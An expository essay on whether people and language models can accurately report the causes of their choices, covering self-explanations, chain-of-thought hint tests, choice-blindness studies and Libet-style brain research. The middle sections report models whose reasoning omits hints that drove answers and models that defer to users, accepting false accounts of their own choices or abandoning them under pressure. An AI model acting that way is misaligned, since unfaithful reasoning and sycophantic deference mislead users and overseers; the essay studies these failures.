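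An explanation can also be useful without naming the cause. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had judges predict how a model would answer an altered version of a yes-or-no question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Judges first saw the original question and the model's answer, and later tried again with the model's explanation. Explanations helped both human and AI judges. The gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. Explanations that the model wrote after answering helped at least as much as its chain of thought.

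The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all of them old. The gain probably arises because an explanation shows what the model treats as true, which helps predict its answers to related questions. In the hiring case, the page about experience would help the director predict the model's choice when one applicant is far more experienced, but it would mislead him when two applicants are similar and the order of the files matters most.

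### One measure for people and models

The 1977 experiment on word pairs included a measure that suits both people and models. Nisbett and Wilson called it the *awareness ratio*. It divides the number of people who say that a cue influenced them by the number whom it did influence. Since nobody can tell which individuals those were, the second number is an estimate:

awareness ratio = R / [N × (p₁ − p₀)]

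N is the number of people who saw the cue, p₁ is the share of them who gave the answer it suggested, p₀ is the share who gave that answer without the cue, and R is the number who reported an influence. If 100 students learn "ocean–moon" and 20 of them say "Tide", but only 10 would have said it anyway, the cue influenced about ten. If five students mention the cue, the ratio of reports to influenced students is 50%. The hint test uses nearly the same method, including a correction for answers that would have changed by chance.

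| Choice and cue | Who explained it | Share of cue-driven choices whose explanation names the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings, position on the table | Shoppers, asked why they chose | 0% |
| Detergents and similar, word pairs | Students, asked why they answered | Close to 0% |
| Detergents and similar, word pairs | Students, asked directly about the pairs | 0% to 244%, depending on the word |
| Exam questions, six kinds of hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its chain of thought | 25% |
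| Exam questions, six kinds of hint | DeepSeek R1, in its chain of thought | 39% |

The models did better than the people on these figures, but the comparison is poor. A professor's opinion is some evidence about the right answer, and a sensible person might follow it openly, whereas the position of a pair of stockings is no evidence of quality. The models may have named their cues more often simply because their cues were better reasons. However, several hints looked like cheating, which could have made a model less likely to mention them.

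The timing also differs, since the shoppers and students explained themselves after choosing, whereas the models produced their chains of thought before answering. The fairest human comparison would be someone thinking aloud while choosing.

The figure of 244% means that, for one word, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the cue could have influenced. This is a weakness in the measure, because anyone who blames every available cue will score well. A high ratio therefore shows awareness only if the same people don't also blame cues that had no effect. The hint test has a milder form of this problem, because a chain of thought can mention a hint that didn't matter.

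*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem that is specific to models. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change an answer. If an answer switches after a researcher adds a hint, the cause might be chance or the altered wording rather than the hint's content. People's choices vary too, but we don't expect them to change because of a comma. Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating each question and by using irrelevant text of the hint's length as a control.

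### An experiment that would be fair

A fair comparison would give people and models the same items, cues and questions. The study of rental homes is a good starting point. Morris and colleagues suggest a useful extension, which is to change how participants choose in a way that would be hard to guess, for instance with a subtle visual cue, and then check whether they can report the change.

For the hiring case, each person and each model could choose between 100 pairs of applicants described by nine attributes. The researchers would decide at random which applicant came first. They could then fit something like

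log(P(A) / P(B)) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w₉(a₉ − b₉) + c·s

where each w is the weight on an attribute, the a's and b's are the two applicants' scores, and s is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. The number c measures the effect of order. Both groups would report how much each attribute had mattered and how much order had, so the same experiment would show whether an agent knows about its ordinary reasons, about the order effect, or about both. (Some people use shortcuts that this formula doesn't fit, and the researchers would need to test for those as well.)

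If someone chooses the first candidate in 60 out of 100 pairs, order probably determined about 20 of the 100 choices, since the other 80 would split evenly between first and second. The models in Rozado's hiring experiment chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, so by the same arithmetic order determined at least 27% of their choices.

After a sample of the choices, the researchers would ask both groups, "Why did you choose this applicant?" They would ask directly about the order of the files only at the end, because asking sooner would draw attention to it. They would also ask about a decoy, such as the colour of a heading, after checking that it had no effect. A participant who blames the decoy as readily as the order is guessing.

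Half of the people would think aloud while choosing, to match models that write a chain of thought, and the other half would explain themselves afterwards, to match models that answer first. The researchers would need the models' raw chain of thought. They would also need people to guess the weights behind another person's choices, and models to guess the weights behind another model's. A model should keep its earlier choices in the conversation, as a person keeps them in memory. A second run without those choices would show how much of the model's accuracy came from rereading them.

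Two statistical problems could still undermine the comparison. A thousand runs of one model are more like one person on a thousand occasions than like a thousand people, so the experiment needs many different models. Also, if order determines 5% of the people's choices and 50% of the models', the models have a much more obvious cause to report. The researchers would have to adjust the pairs, perhaps by making the applicants more or less alike, until order determined about the same share of choices in both groups.

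## Defending an option one did not pick, in people and in models

Nisbett and Wilson could estimate how many people a cue had influenced, but not which ones, so they could rarely prove that any one person's explanation was false. Choice-blindness experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter secretly changes what the person receives after the choice is made. If someone picks a photograph of a blonde woman, receives one of a dark-haired woman and says they chose it for the dark hair, that can't have been their reason.

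### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of black-and-white photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face. He laid the photographs face down, slid the card hidden behind the chosen photograph across the table and covered the chosen photograph with his sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

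Each person judged 15 pairs, with swaps on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter bungled it, so the researchers excluded them, leaving 118 people and 354 swaps.

The share of swaps people noticed depends on what counts as noticing. On 46 trials, or 13%, they objected at once or gave some other sign that something was wrong. After the last pair, the researchers interviewed everyone with increasingly pointed questions and finally described the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed it could look through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. Counting these picks, even from people who also picked photographs that nobody had swapped, raised the total to only 26%. The researchers also tried leaving out every trial after a person's first detection, because someone who has caught one swap starts looking for others, and this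 lowered the total.

People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they still caught no more than 27% on the spot. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result either, because eye tracking in an earlier computer version showed that people looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. Before revealing the trick, the interviewer described a hypothetical experiment in which the faces were swapped. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed.

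The researchers also compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the reasons were. The reasons were short, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones. People questioned their motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of answers.

Some answers mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, and these are certainly confabulations if the speaker was sincere. Others fitted only the face the person had really chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had picked her because she smiled. Many would have suited either face. The reasons people gave for their real choices looked much like the reasons they gave for the swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people may therefore be confabulating about their real choices too,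 but the similarity is no reason to think so, because a confabulated reason can look just like a genuine one. The study of rental homes also found that people can report quite accurately how much each attribute mattered to them.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Faces are hard to describe, so people might do better with something they can name. For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to choose between two jams and between two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside. While one experimenter asked the shopper for a rating, the other turned the jar upside down, so that when the shopper tried her favourite again, she got the one she had rejected. The experimenters made one swap per shopper, either in the jam or the tea.

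Shoppers objected at once to about 14% of the swaps. For another 6% or 7%, they said afterwards that they had noticed, and for about 12% they remarked that the sample tasted or smelled different the second time without realising that it was the wrong one. Together these make up about a third of the swaps. Detection was higher for the least similar pairs than for the most similar, but it stayed below half even for cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or mango and aniseed tea. The shoppers rated the products as easy to tell apart (7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea).

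Most people care more about their views on government surveillance than about which jam they like. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how far they agreed with a list of statements. Half rated abstract moral principles and half rated political issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight terrorism. The statements were on a slip of paper that came off when the participant turned the page over, revealing a second version underneath. Participants then read aloud and explained three statements, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had rated but still appeared next to their handwritten ratings.

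Participants spotted 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed political issues straight away. The more strongly they had agreed or disagreed, the more likely they were to notice, but they still missed 31% of the reversals where they had given the most extreme rating. Politically active people caught more reversals among the political issues than among the principles. People who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than anyone else. Fifty-three percent of participants argued unmistakably for the opposite of their original view at least once.

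These rates are well above the 13% for faces. One reason may be that people care more about the questions. Another is that objecting was easier, because a participant could say she must have misread the statement, whereas objecting to a photograph meant telling the experimenter he had handed her the wrong one.

Hall and colleagues also suggest that argument plays a larger part in moral judgement than theories based on feeling allow. If people reached their verdicts by gut feeling, as Haidt thinks, the reversed statement ought to have felt wrong, but it often didn't. Hall and colleagues may be right, though people who argue well for whatever position they are shown could also be doing what Haidt describes, finding reasons for a verdict they already have.

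### Noticing without saying so

All these figures depend on participants reporting the swap, and some might notice it but say nothing, out of politeness or because they think the experimenter wants them to carry on. Hall and colleagues reply that they told shoppers about the trick before asking whether they had noticed it, so anyone who wanted to please them or avoid looking foolish had a reason to say yes. Shoppers were also often surprised to hear about the swap, and those who missed it were as confident in their choice as shoppers whose samples had not been swapped.

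One of their results is hard to reconcile with this defence. They promised half the shoppers their chosen product as a gift, expecting this to make them pay closer attention. The promise made no difference for jam, but for tea, shoppers who expected a gift reported 20% of the swaps and the others reported 46%. The gift could not have changed how similar mango and aniseed smell. The researchers suggest that gifts may make people less willing to complain, or that shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed more than they did, and favour the second explanation. Under either explanation, shoppers' reports depended on something besides what they had smelled.

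Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested directly whether people notice more than they report. In their first experiment, 41 people made 30 choices between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, guessing which had scored higher for beauty. On eight trials, participants then saw the rejected photograph for five seconds in place of the one they had chosen, and were asked to explain their choice. They objected to 56% of the swaps. After the researchers explained the swaps, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30, with few mistakes.

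The ten people who had never objected picked out as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the photograph on the screen. On the swaps they had noticed, these people weren't confabulating, because they knew the reasons weren't their own.

Thirty of the 41 mentioned the changes before the researchers revealed anything, so the main explanation can't be that people missed a swap at the time and identified it afterwards by remembering which photograph appeared and realising they would never have preferred it.

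Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after swaps than after real choices, including swaps that people did not comment on. For swaps that people neither mentioned nor picked out later, the first experiment provided only 16 usable recordings, and the difference was not significant in the main analysis. It was significant in a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces. Even a clear result would not show what the person was aware of. According to Grassi and colleagues, an earlier team that found similar widening attributed it to mental effort and concluded that the participants hadn't noticed.

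The second experiment gives more support to choice blindness than the first. People let 68 swapped faces pass and could pick out only 20 of them afterwards. But they could also pick out only 53% of the swaps they had objected to aloud, so this test misses many swaps that people noticed. If those who noticed silently remembered as well as those who spoke up, then after allowing for guesses, people noticed roughly half of the swaps they let pass. This crude estimate suggests that silent noticing and real blindness are both common with faces.

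A card trick may produce different proportions from a computer task. Someone at a computer can blame a mismatch on a slip of the finger. But someone who has just watched the experimenter slide her a photograph has excellent evidence that it is the one she chose, and she would have to doubt what she saw to trust her memory.

### Whether people have forgotten

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) tested whether people miss a swap because they have forgotten what they chose. The researchers had 88 people rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces, then showed them their ratings and asked them to explain some. Three of the ratings shown were wrong by three points on a ten-point scale, and participants noticed 40.5% of these. After a set of questionnaires, the researchers told participants that some ratings had been false and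 asked for the original ones.

Forgetting seems unlikely to explain why people missed the changes, because they almost never gave the false rating as their own when asked to recall what they had chosen. Across all the altered trials, they repeated the false rating 2.7% of the time and recalled the original exactly 46.6% of the time, about as often as they recalled unaltered ratings. They recalled the original on 52% of the trials where they had noticed the change and 43% where they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Their recalled ratings did shift toward the false ones, by about a quarter of a point on average. It seems that people often still had the information they needed to notice a change but didn't check it against what they saw.

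A three-point change is a milder deception than a swapped photograph, because the face and often the general verdict stay the same. Johansson, Hall and Sikström swapped pictures of faces and abstract patterns, and found that people often remembered the substitute as the one they had chosen. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) altered people's answers to questions about a short film they had just watched, and most participants missed the change even though the film gave them facts to check against. Forgetting probably contributes in some of these experiments, but Sagana and colleagues' result shows that people can miss a change even when they haven't forgotten.

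### People who judge AI answers

Developers often improve a language model by paying human annotators to say which of two answers is better, then training the model to produce the kind of answer the annotators prefer. Wu ran a choice-blindness experiment on this work, then put similar questions to models that can do the same job.

Fifty annotators recruited online each judged 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, after the annotator chose, the next page showed only the rejected answer, labeled as the one they had selected, with a request to justify it. Annotators raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raised no objection to any of their four.

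In one pair, both answers explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. An annotator chose the one about Venus shining in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

Such clear cases were a minority. Wu had language models compare each justification with both answers, without telling them which annotators had objected, and then checked the results. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% drew on the answer the annotator had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either ("Good response. I like it"). In the remaining 9%, the annotator pointed out the swap.

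So the rate of provable confabulation is about a fifth, much lower than 91%. Annotators who described the answer they had really chosen may have written from memory without reading the page carefully, and what they wrote may well have been true. Others noticed the swap but didn't object, including nine who described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

Many of the choices may also have been nearly arbitrary. Annotators agreed with the verdicts already recorded for these pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Someone who has no real preference between two chatbot answers, and is being paid to finish the task, has little reason to object when the wrong one is shown as their choice.

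### Fifteen models

Wu then gave 200 pairs of answers to each of fifteen models. A model first chose the better answer and explained why. In the next message, the user calmly congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. The model's original choice and explanation were still in the conversation. Nine models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

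In a second version, the model's first message contained only the letter of its choice, with no explanation. Four models accepted the false report significantly more often in this version, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often. Six caught nearly every false report in both versions. Wu's summary of the paper says that removing the reasoning makes blindness surge from near zero to over 50%, which is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of the models in general.

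In a third version, the user correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, said the other was much better, and told the model to reconsider. The thirteen models that ran this version properly gave way at a median rate of 91.4%.

| Experiment | What misled the person or model | What could correct it | Let pass at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, card trick | The wrong photograph | Memory | 87% |
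| Jam and tea | The wrong sample | Memory | About 86% |
| Moral principles | A reversed statement | Memory | 66% |
| Political issues | A reversed statement | Memory | 51% |
| Colour photographs | The wrong picture on a screen | Memory | 44% |
| AI answers, judged by people | The wrong answer on a web page | Memory | 91% |
| AI answers, nine models | A user's remark | Earlier choice and explanation, still in the text | At most 1.5% |
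| AI answers, six models | A user's remark | Earlier choice and explanation, still in the text | 4.1% to 33% |
| AI answers, DeepSeek-R1 | A user's remark | Earlier choice only, still in the text | 51.7% |

The models look far better than the people, but their task was far easier. A human participant had only her memory to contradict the photograph in her hand, whereas the models had the true record in front of them and only a remark contradicting it. An equivalent human test would leave the participant holding the photograph she had chosen while the experimenter described the other one as her choice. Almost everyone would notice, though some might not say so out of politeness.

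DeepSeek-R1 accepted half of the false reports even though the letter it had chosen was one message back, so forgetting doesn't explain this result either. It may have processed that letter and still produced the answer the user seemed to want. In the first version, its earlier explanation was there too, so a case for the other answer had to contradict a whole paragraph, which may be why it accepted so few false reports. The experiment can't show whether the model processed the letter or failed to use it at all.

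The 91.4% measures how often models gave way under pressure, not choice blindness. The user had just told the model what it chose, so it had nothing to notice. Giving way might reflect a change of mind or a habit of deferring to users, but deference is more likely because models abandoned their choices so quickly and for no stated reason. Wu treats choice blindness and giving way under pressure as separate failures, and the results support this, since models that corrected nearly every calm false report still gave way under pressure. No one put annotators under the same pressure, so there is no human figure to compare with 91.4%, though Grassi and colleagues' silent participants suggest that the human figure wouldn't be zero.

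Some details of the study call for caution. It is a single-author preprint, and many of the models it tested are now old. Another model judged whether each reply counted as acceptance, though a second model agreed with it in about 96% of cases. Wu also removed the chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and one other reasoning model, so those two models presumably couldn't reread the reasoning that had led to their choice.

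Wu reports that models accepted false reports more readily when their preference was weak. This would match the moral survey, but the measure of preference strength is doubtful. It counted a preference as strong if the model had chosen the same answer as the original human annotators and weak if it hadn't, yet a model can disagree with the annotators and still be quite sure of its answer.

### Recognising a choice and having deliberated over it

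Suppose the manager chose B but defends A because a form wrongly lists A as her choice. She fails the recognition test, but it is less clear that this is evidence that she didn't deliberate when she chose B.

A manager with a severe memory disorder might spend an afternoon weighing the two candidates' files, choose B for B's experience, and remember nothing about it the next morning. She would then defend whichever name was on the form, even though she had deliberated. So an agent can deliberate without being able to recognise its choice later.

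A missed swap could still be evidence of how carefully someone weighed the options. If the manager had carefully compared B's six years in the job with A's two, praising A's experience should seem odd to her. Johansson and colleagues propose using swaps in roughly this way to estimate how much detail people's decisions contain. But the evidence is weak if people often notice the swap and say nothing, or remember their choice and don't check. A third of the annotators' justifications described the answer they had originally chosen, so they may have kept their original reasons even when they didn't object to the swap.

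Recognition matters more when a decision takes several days. Suppose the manager concludes on Monday that the job needs experience more than qualifications, and opens her notes on Wednesday to finish the comparison. If someone has reversed that conclusion in her notes and she continues from the altered version, her reasoning on Monday no longer helps decide who gets the job. To test for this, a researcher would have to change an interim conclusion before the decision, whereas the swap experiments all changed the outcome afterwards.

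The director may have to tell the unsuccessful applicant why she didn't get the job. If the manager will defend whichever name is on the form, her explanation is no use to that applicant, and a clerical error could get the wrong person hired with the manager's support. The firm can guard against this by recording each decision, whether a person or a model made it, and the reasons given at the time.

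The recognition test should therefore be removed from the puzzle's first claim, that deliberating requires passing all three tests. Failing it would then no longer be a reason to say that people or models don't deliberate. The puzzle remains, because people can still fail the reasons test or the weighing test on choices they believed they were thinking over.

### Matching memory across people and models

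Nobody can give a model a human memory, but it is easy to give people what the models had. People and models could judge the same pairs of applicants, with twenty other pairs between each choice and the question about it, so that both would have to find the right entry or remember it. The researchers would vary what was left of the original choice:

| What remains of the choice | People | Models |
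|---|---|---|
| Choice and reasons | Their own written answer stays on the screen | The earlier answer stays in the conversation |
| Choice only | Only the letter stays on the screen | Only the letter stays in the conversation |
| Nothing | They rely on memory | The earlier answer is gone |

The first two rows allow a fair comparison between people and models, but the last row does not. A model with no record of its choice can only look at the two applicants and choose again, and a fresh copy could do that equally well. People can choose again too, so the researchers should also show each pair to strangers and have them guess what the participant chose. Any advantage the participant has over the strangers comes from memory.

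The deception should also take the same form for people and models. In one version, someone would make a false remark about the choice. In the other, the researchers would alter the record. For a model, they could leave a page of reasoning that favours B and change only the final recommendation to A. This is the closest match to the card trick, because the recommendation the model receives conflicts with its earlier reasoning. The researchers could give people an altered copy of their own notes.

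To separate noticing from complying, the researchers could warn both groups that the software reporting their choices sometimes records them wrongly, so that correcting a false report offends nobody. After the explanation, they would ask which applicant the participant originally chose, and pay people for correct answers. They can ask a model in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect later trials. They would have to ask people at the end, or ask a separate group, because the question would make people suspicious in any later trials. An agent that defends A and then correctly says it chose B was complying. If it says it chose A, it either failed to notice or is still complying, though payment should make continued compliance less likely in people.

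Many of the reports should be true, since an agent that objected to every report would catch every false one. A standard measure takes account of this:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of false reports that the agent rejects, F is the share of true reports that it rejects, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent that can't tell true reports from false ones scores zero, however often it objects. Grassi and colleagues' participants averaged 2.73 for colour photographs and 1.23 for faces when they picked out swaps afterwards.

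The researchers would need a better measure of how strong each preference was. They could have each model judge a pair many times, in both orders, and see how consistently it favoured one applicant. People would remember a pair they had just judged, so the researchers could instead ask them to rate their confidence, or to judge the pair again after a few weeks.

Comparing people with models is also difficult because a person who has caught one swap will look for the next, while a model can start every trial in a new conversation. In the colour-photograph experiment, only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first swap, and objections became more common as the experiment went on. The fairest comparison would use only each person's first false report, but matching the number of trials one model can complete in an afternoon would then require hundreds of people.

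A probe could do for models roughly what pupil recordings do for people. If it could distinguish true reports from false ones using the activations of a model that accepted both, those activations contained information about the mismatch. Researchers would then have to steer the activations to test whether the model could use that information.

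## Whether brain activity before a human decision shows that it was already made

Choice-blindness experiments test what people know about a choice after they have made it. Other experiments record brain activity in the seconds before a choice to find out whether the choice was settled before the person was aware of deciding. If so, conscious weighing came too late to affect the choice, and people would fail the weighing test even on choices that feel entirely their own.

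### Libet's clock

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983), five students each watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, they could flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions the researchers also asked them not to plan the moment but to let the urge appear on its own. A few seconds after moving, the students reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. On average, this reported time of intention, which the literature calls W, came 204 milliseconds before the muscle became active.

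Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential. It is too faint to measure reliably in one recording, so the researchers took 40 recordings, aligned them to when the muscle became active, and averaged them. When the students reported no planning, the main build-up began about 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active and about 350 milliseconds before W. When they had planned some of the movements, it began more than a second before the muscle became active and about 800 milliseconds before W.

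Libet (1999) argued that, on the traditional view of free will, the conscious wish to act should appear before or at the onset of the readiness potential and then cause the brain to act. Since the wish came later, he concluded that the brain had started the movement unconsciously. The recordings show when some activity began but not what it was doing, so they do not justify many readers' assumption that the decision was made at the onset of the readiness potential.

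The students' timings were not exact. When they timed the movement instead of the wish to move, they placed it 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They also placed a faint pulse to the hand 47 milliseconds too early. Correcting W, the reported time of the wish, for that second error moves it to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which slightly widens the gap between the start of the brain activity and the wish. Three of the five students said that a few of their movements had surprised them and that they had felt no earlier urge.

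Averaging is a more serious limitation, because it gives one onset for 40 movements and can't show that the activity began before the wish each time. In a partial check, Libet and colleagues found that no individual report came before the averaged onset in 26 of 36 series. But if the readiness potential produces the wish, an earlier onset should go with an earlier wish. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer compared movements with early and late reports in 1999 and didn't find this relationship.

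In a 2021 meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments, Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese found broadly the same order of events that Libet had reported. However, most of the philosophical argument depends on the size of the gap between the start of the brain activity and the reported intention, which remained uncertain because few studies had measured both.

### Brain scans and single neurons

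In Libet's task, people chose only when to move. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues also let people choose *which* of two buttons to press, left or right, while a scanner measured changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Participants watched a stream of letters and reported which one was on the screen when they decided. A classifier trained on the scans could distinguish left presses from right ones using activity from several seconds before the reported decision, or up to ten seconds before when allowing for the slow blood-oxygen response. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* identifies the regions involved as the precuneus and the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain.

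The classifier used brain scans to predict which button people would press, and it was right about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If the brain had already settled on a button, and the scan could detect this, we would expect much higher accuracy. A slight leaning towards one side, or a habit, would explain 60% equally well. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program given only people's previous presses could predict the next one about as well.

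Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, raise a subtler problem by imagining a man who wanders at random in a room with a button on the left wall and another on the right. Whenever he bumps into a wall he presses its button, but the buttons work only at rare, random moments, so a light hardly ever flashes. The researchers collected the steps that led up to each flash and trained a classifier to tell left flashes from right ones. It succeeded well above chance long before the flash, because a man who is about to touch the left wall was probably near it shortly before. Yet nobody watching him could have predicted the next flash, because when he is near the left wall, he will almost certainly wander off again before either button works.

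Soon's classifier also worked backwards from presses that had already happened. It is uncertain whether this explains its success, because the wanderer's position would have to change slowly enough to leave a trace for several seconds. But the example shows that sorting past trials correctly is different from predicting future ones.

Itzhak Fried and colleagues obtained a much stronger signal in 2011. Their twelve participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons, so the researchers could record single neurons during Libet's task. Many neurons gradually changed their firing rate over about a second and a half before W, the time at which patients reported deciding. A classifier using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in starting movements, could detect an approaching decision with over 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds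 before W. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* reports that when patients chose which hand to use, firing rose more on the side of the brain that controls the hand they then moved.

So the early activity is not just an artefact of recording through the scalp. But the 80% measures how well the classifier could tell activity shortly before a decision from activity earlier in the same trial. Because every trial ended in a movement, it doesn't measure how often activity in the same neurons builds up in the same way and no movement follows.

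### A signal that wanders up to a threshold

The main alternative to Libet's reading comes from Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene's *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012). They suggest that activity in the motor system rises and falls all the time, and that a person who has agreed to move, but at no set time, moves when it happens to rise far enough. On this account, most of the readiness potential comes before the brain's decision to move now, which happens only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to W.

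The model is a leaky accumulator, which psychologists also use to explain how people judge uncertain evidence. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, break the change in the signal at each step into three parts:

Δxᵢ = I·Δt + c·ξᵢ·√Δt − k·xᵢ·Δt

- xᵢ is the level of the signal at step i. It starts at zero, and Δxᵢ is how much it changes before the next step.
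- Δt is the length of a step.
- I is a constant push upwards. In a task about evidence it would be the average strength of the evidence. Here it stands for the demand to make a movement at some point, and Bogler and colleagues call it the "imperative".
- ξᵢ is random noise, drawn afresh at each step and as likely to be negative as positive, and c sets its size.
- k is the leak. The higher the signal, the more of it drains away at each step.

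The person moves when x reaches a threshold, β. With the values Schurger and colleagues chose, the push and the leak balance at a level below β, so x reaches the threshold only when noise raises it further.

### Four coins

A small example shows why this produces a ramp in the average. Four coins lie on a table, and at each step someone picks one at random and tosses it again. The signal x is the number of heads, and the "movement" happens whenever x reaches four.

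This is a version of the equation. If x coins show heads, their number changes by ½ − x/4 on average at the next step. When each step lasts one unit of time, the push I is therefore ½ and the leak k is ¼. They balance at two heads, below the threshold of four. The noise comes from which coin gets picked and how it lands.

Now let the coins run for a long time, note every moment when a fourth head appears, and average the number of heads at each step leading up to those moments:

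| Steps before the fourth head | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of heads | 2.08 | 2.32 | 2.42 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 3 | 4 |

The average number of heads rises slowly and then faster, much as the readiness potential does once its sign is reversed. One step before the end there must be three heads, because only one coin can change at a time. Further back, the average moves a quarter of the way to two with each step, because the process is statistically the same in reverse. The average rises because we collected only the stretches that ended at four heads, and nothing in the process pushes the coins toward that result. An average over stretches chosen at random would stay at two.

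The example also shows that a signal can predict an event that is not yet settled. Four heads are more likely to come up soon when there are three heads than when there are two. But at the next step, the number of heads has only a 1/8 chance of rising from three to four and a 3/8 chance of falling to two. Otherwise it stays the same. An experimenter who looks only at the runs that reached four will miss the ones that fell back.

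(In the actual model, the signal starts again from zero after each movement, which changes the early part of the curve but not the reason for the rise.)

### How good the evidence for the model is

Schurger and colleagues tested the model by repeating Libet's task with 16 people and setting the model's push, leak and threshold to fit how long people waited before moving. With those values fixed, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential up to the last 150 milliseconds. They attribute the activity in that final stretch to carrying out the movement.

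The researchers then interrupted participants at unpredictable moments with a click, the signal to press the button immediately. If brain activity is always rising and falling, some clicks should come when it is already near the threshold, and responses to those clicks should be faster. The voltage drifted negative before both fast and slow responses, but in the last half-second before the click it was significantly more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Preparation for the click can't explain the difference, because participants didn't know when it would come. The researchers also excluded trials in which participants said "coincidence" to report that they had been about to move anyway, about 4% of the total.

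Schurger and colleagues say this shows only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations. Bogler and colleagues are stricter, noting that no one has measured these fluctuations on single trials and shown that they generate the readiness potential. The fluctuations are so far only an assumption of the model, and a very different model also fits. In that model, each trial starts with a randomly chosen level and speed, and the signal then rises in a straight line with no further noise. The moment of movement is fixed from the start of the trial, yet this model also produces realistic waiting times and a realistic readiness potential, and it predicts faster responses to clicks when the signal is high.

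The shape of the readiness potential can't show whether the brain settled the moment of movement early or late. But the usual reading of Libet, which puts the decision at the onset of the readiness potential, fits neither model. In the straight-line model everything is fixed when the trial begins, and in Schurger's model nothing is fixed until the end.

Bogler and colleagues also object to summaries of Schurger's model that imply noise alone moves the signal. In their simulations, the push had contributed an average of 0.7 units by the time the signal reached the threshold of 0.298, though the leak had drained much of this, while the noise had contributed about zero on average. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door, and the noise to a weak person whose slight rattle finally gets it open. The noise explains why some trials last longer than others. The push represents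 the demand to move, so the largest influence in the model is something the participants knew about and had accepted.

Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before people acted on their own initiative. Their accumulator model could reproduce this only if the noise shrank as the action approached, which suggests some consistent preparation as well as random drift. It is also unclear what the noise consists of. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, mention evidence that people tend to press the button while breathing out. They tried to influence the timing by having 78 people put a hand in cold water first, but this had no effect.

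### Choices that matter

Nobody has any reason to flex a wrist now instead of a second later. If the readiness potential reflects noise settling a matter that reasons leave open, it ought to shrink when people have reasons to choose. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this by showing people the names of two charities at a time. In some blocks, participants pressed a key to choose which charity should get $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever key they pressed. (A lottery decided which of the choices the researchers actually paid out.)

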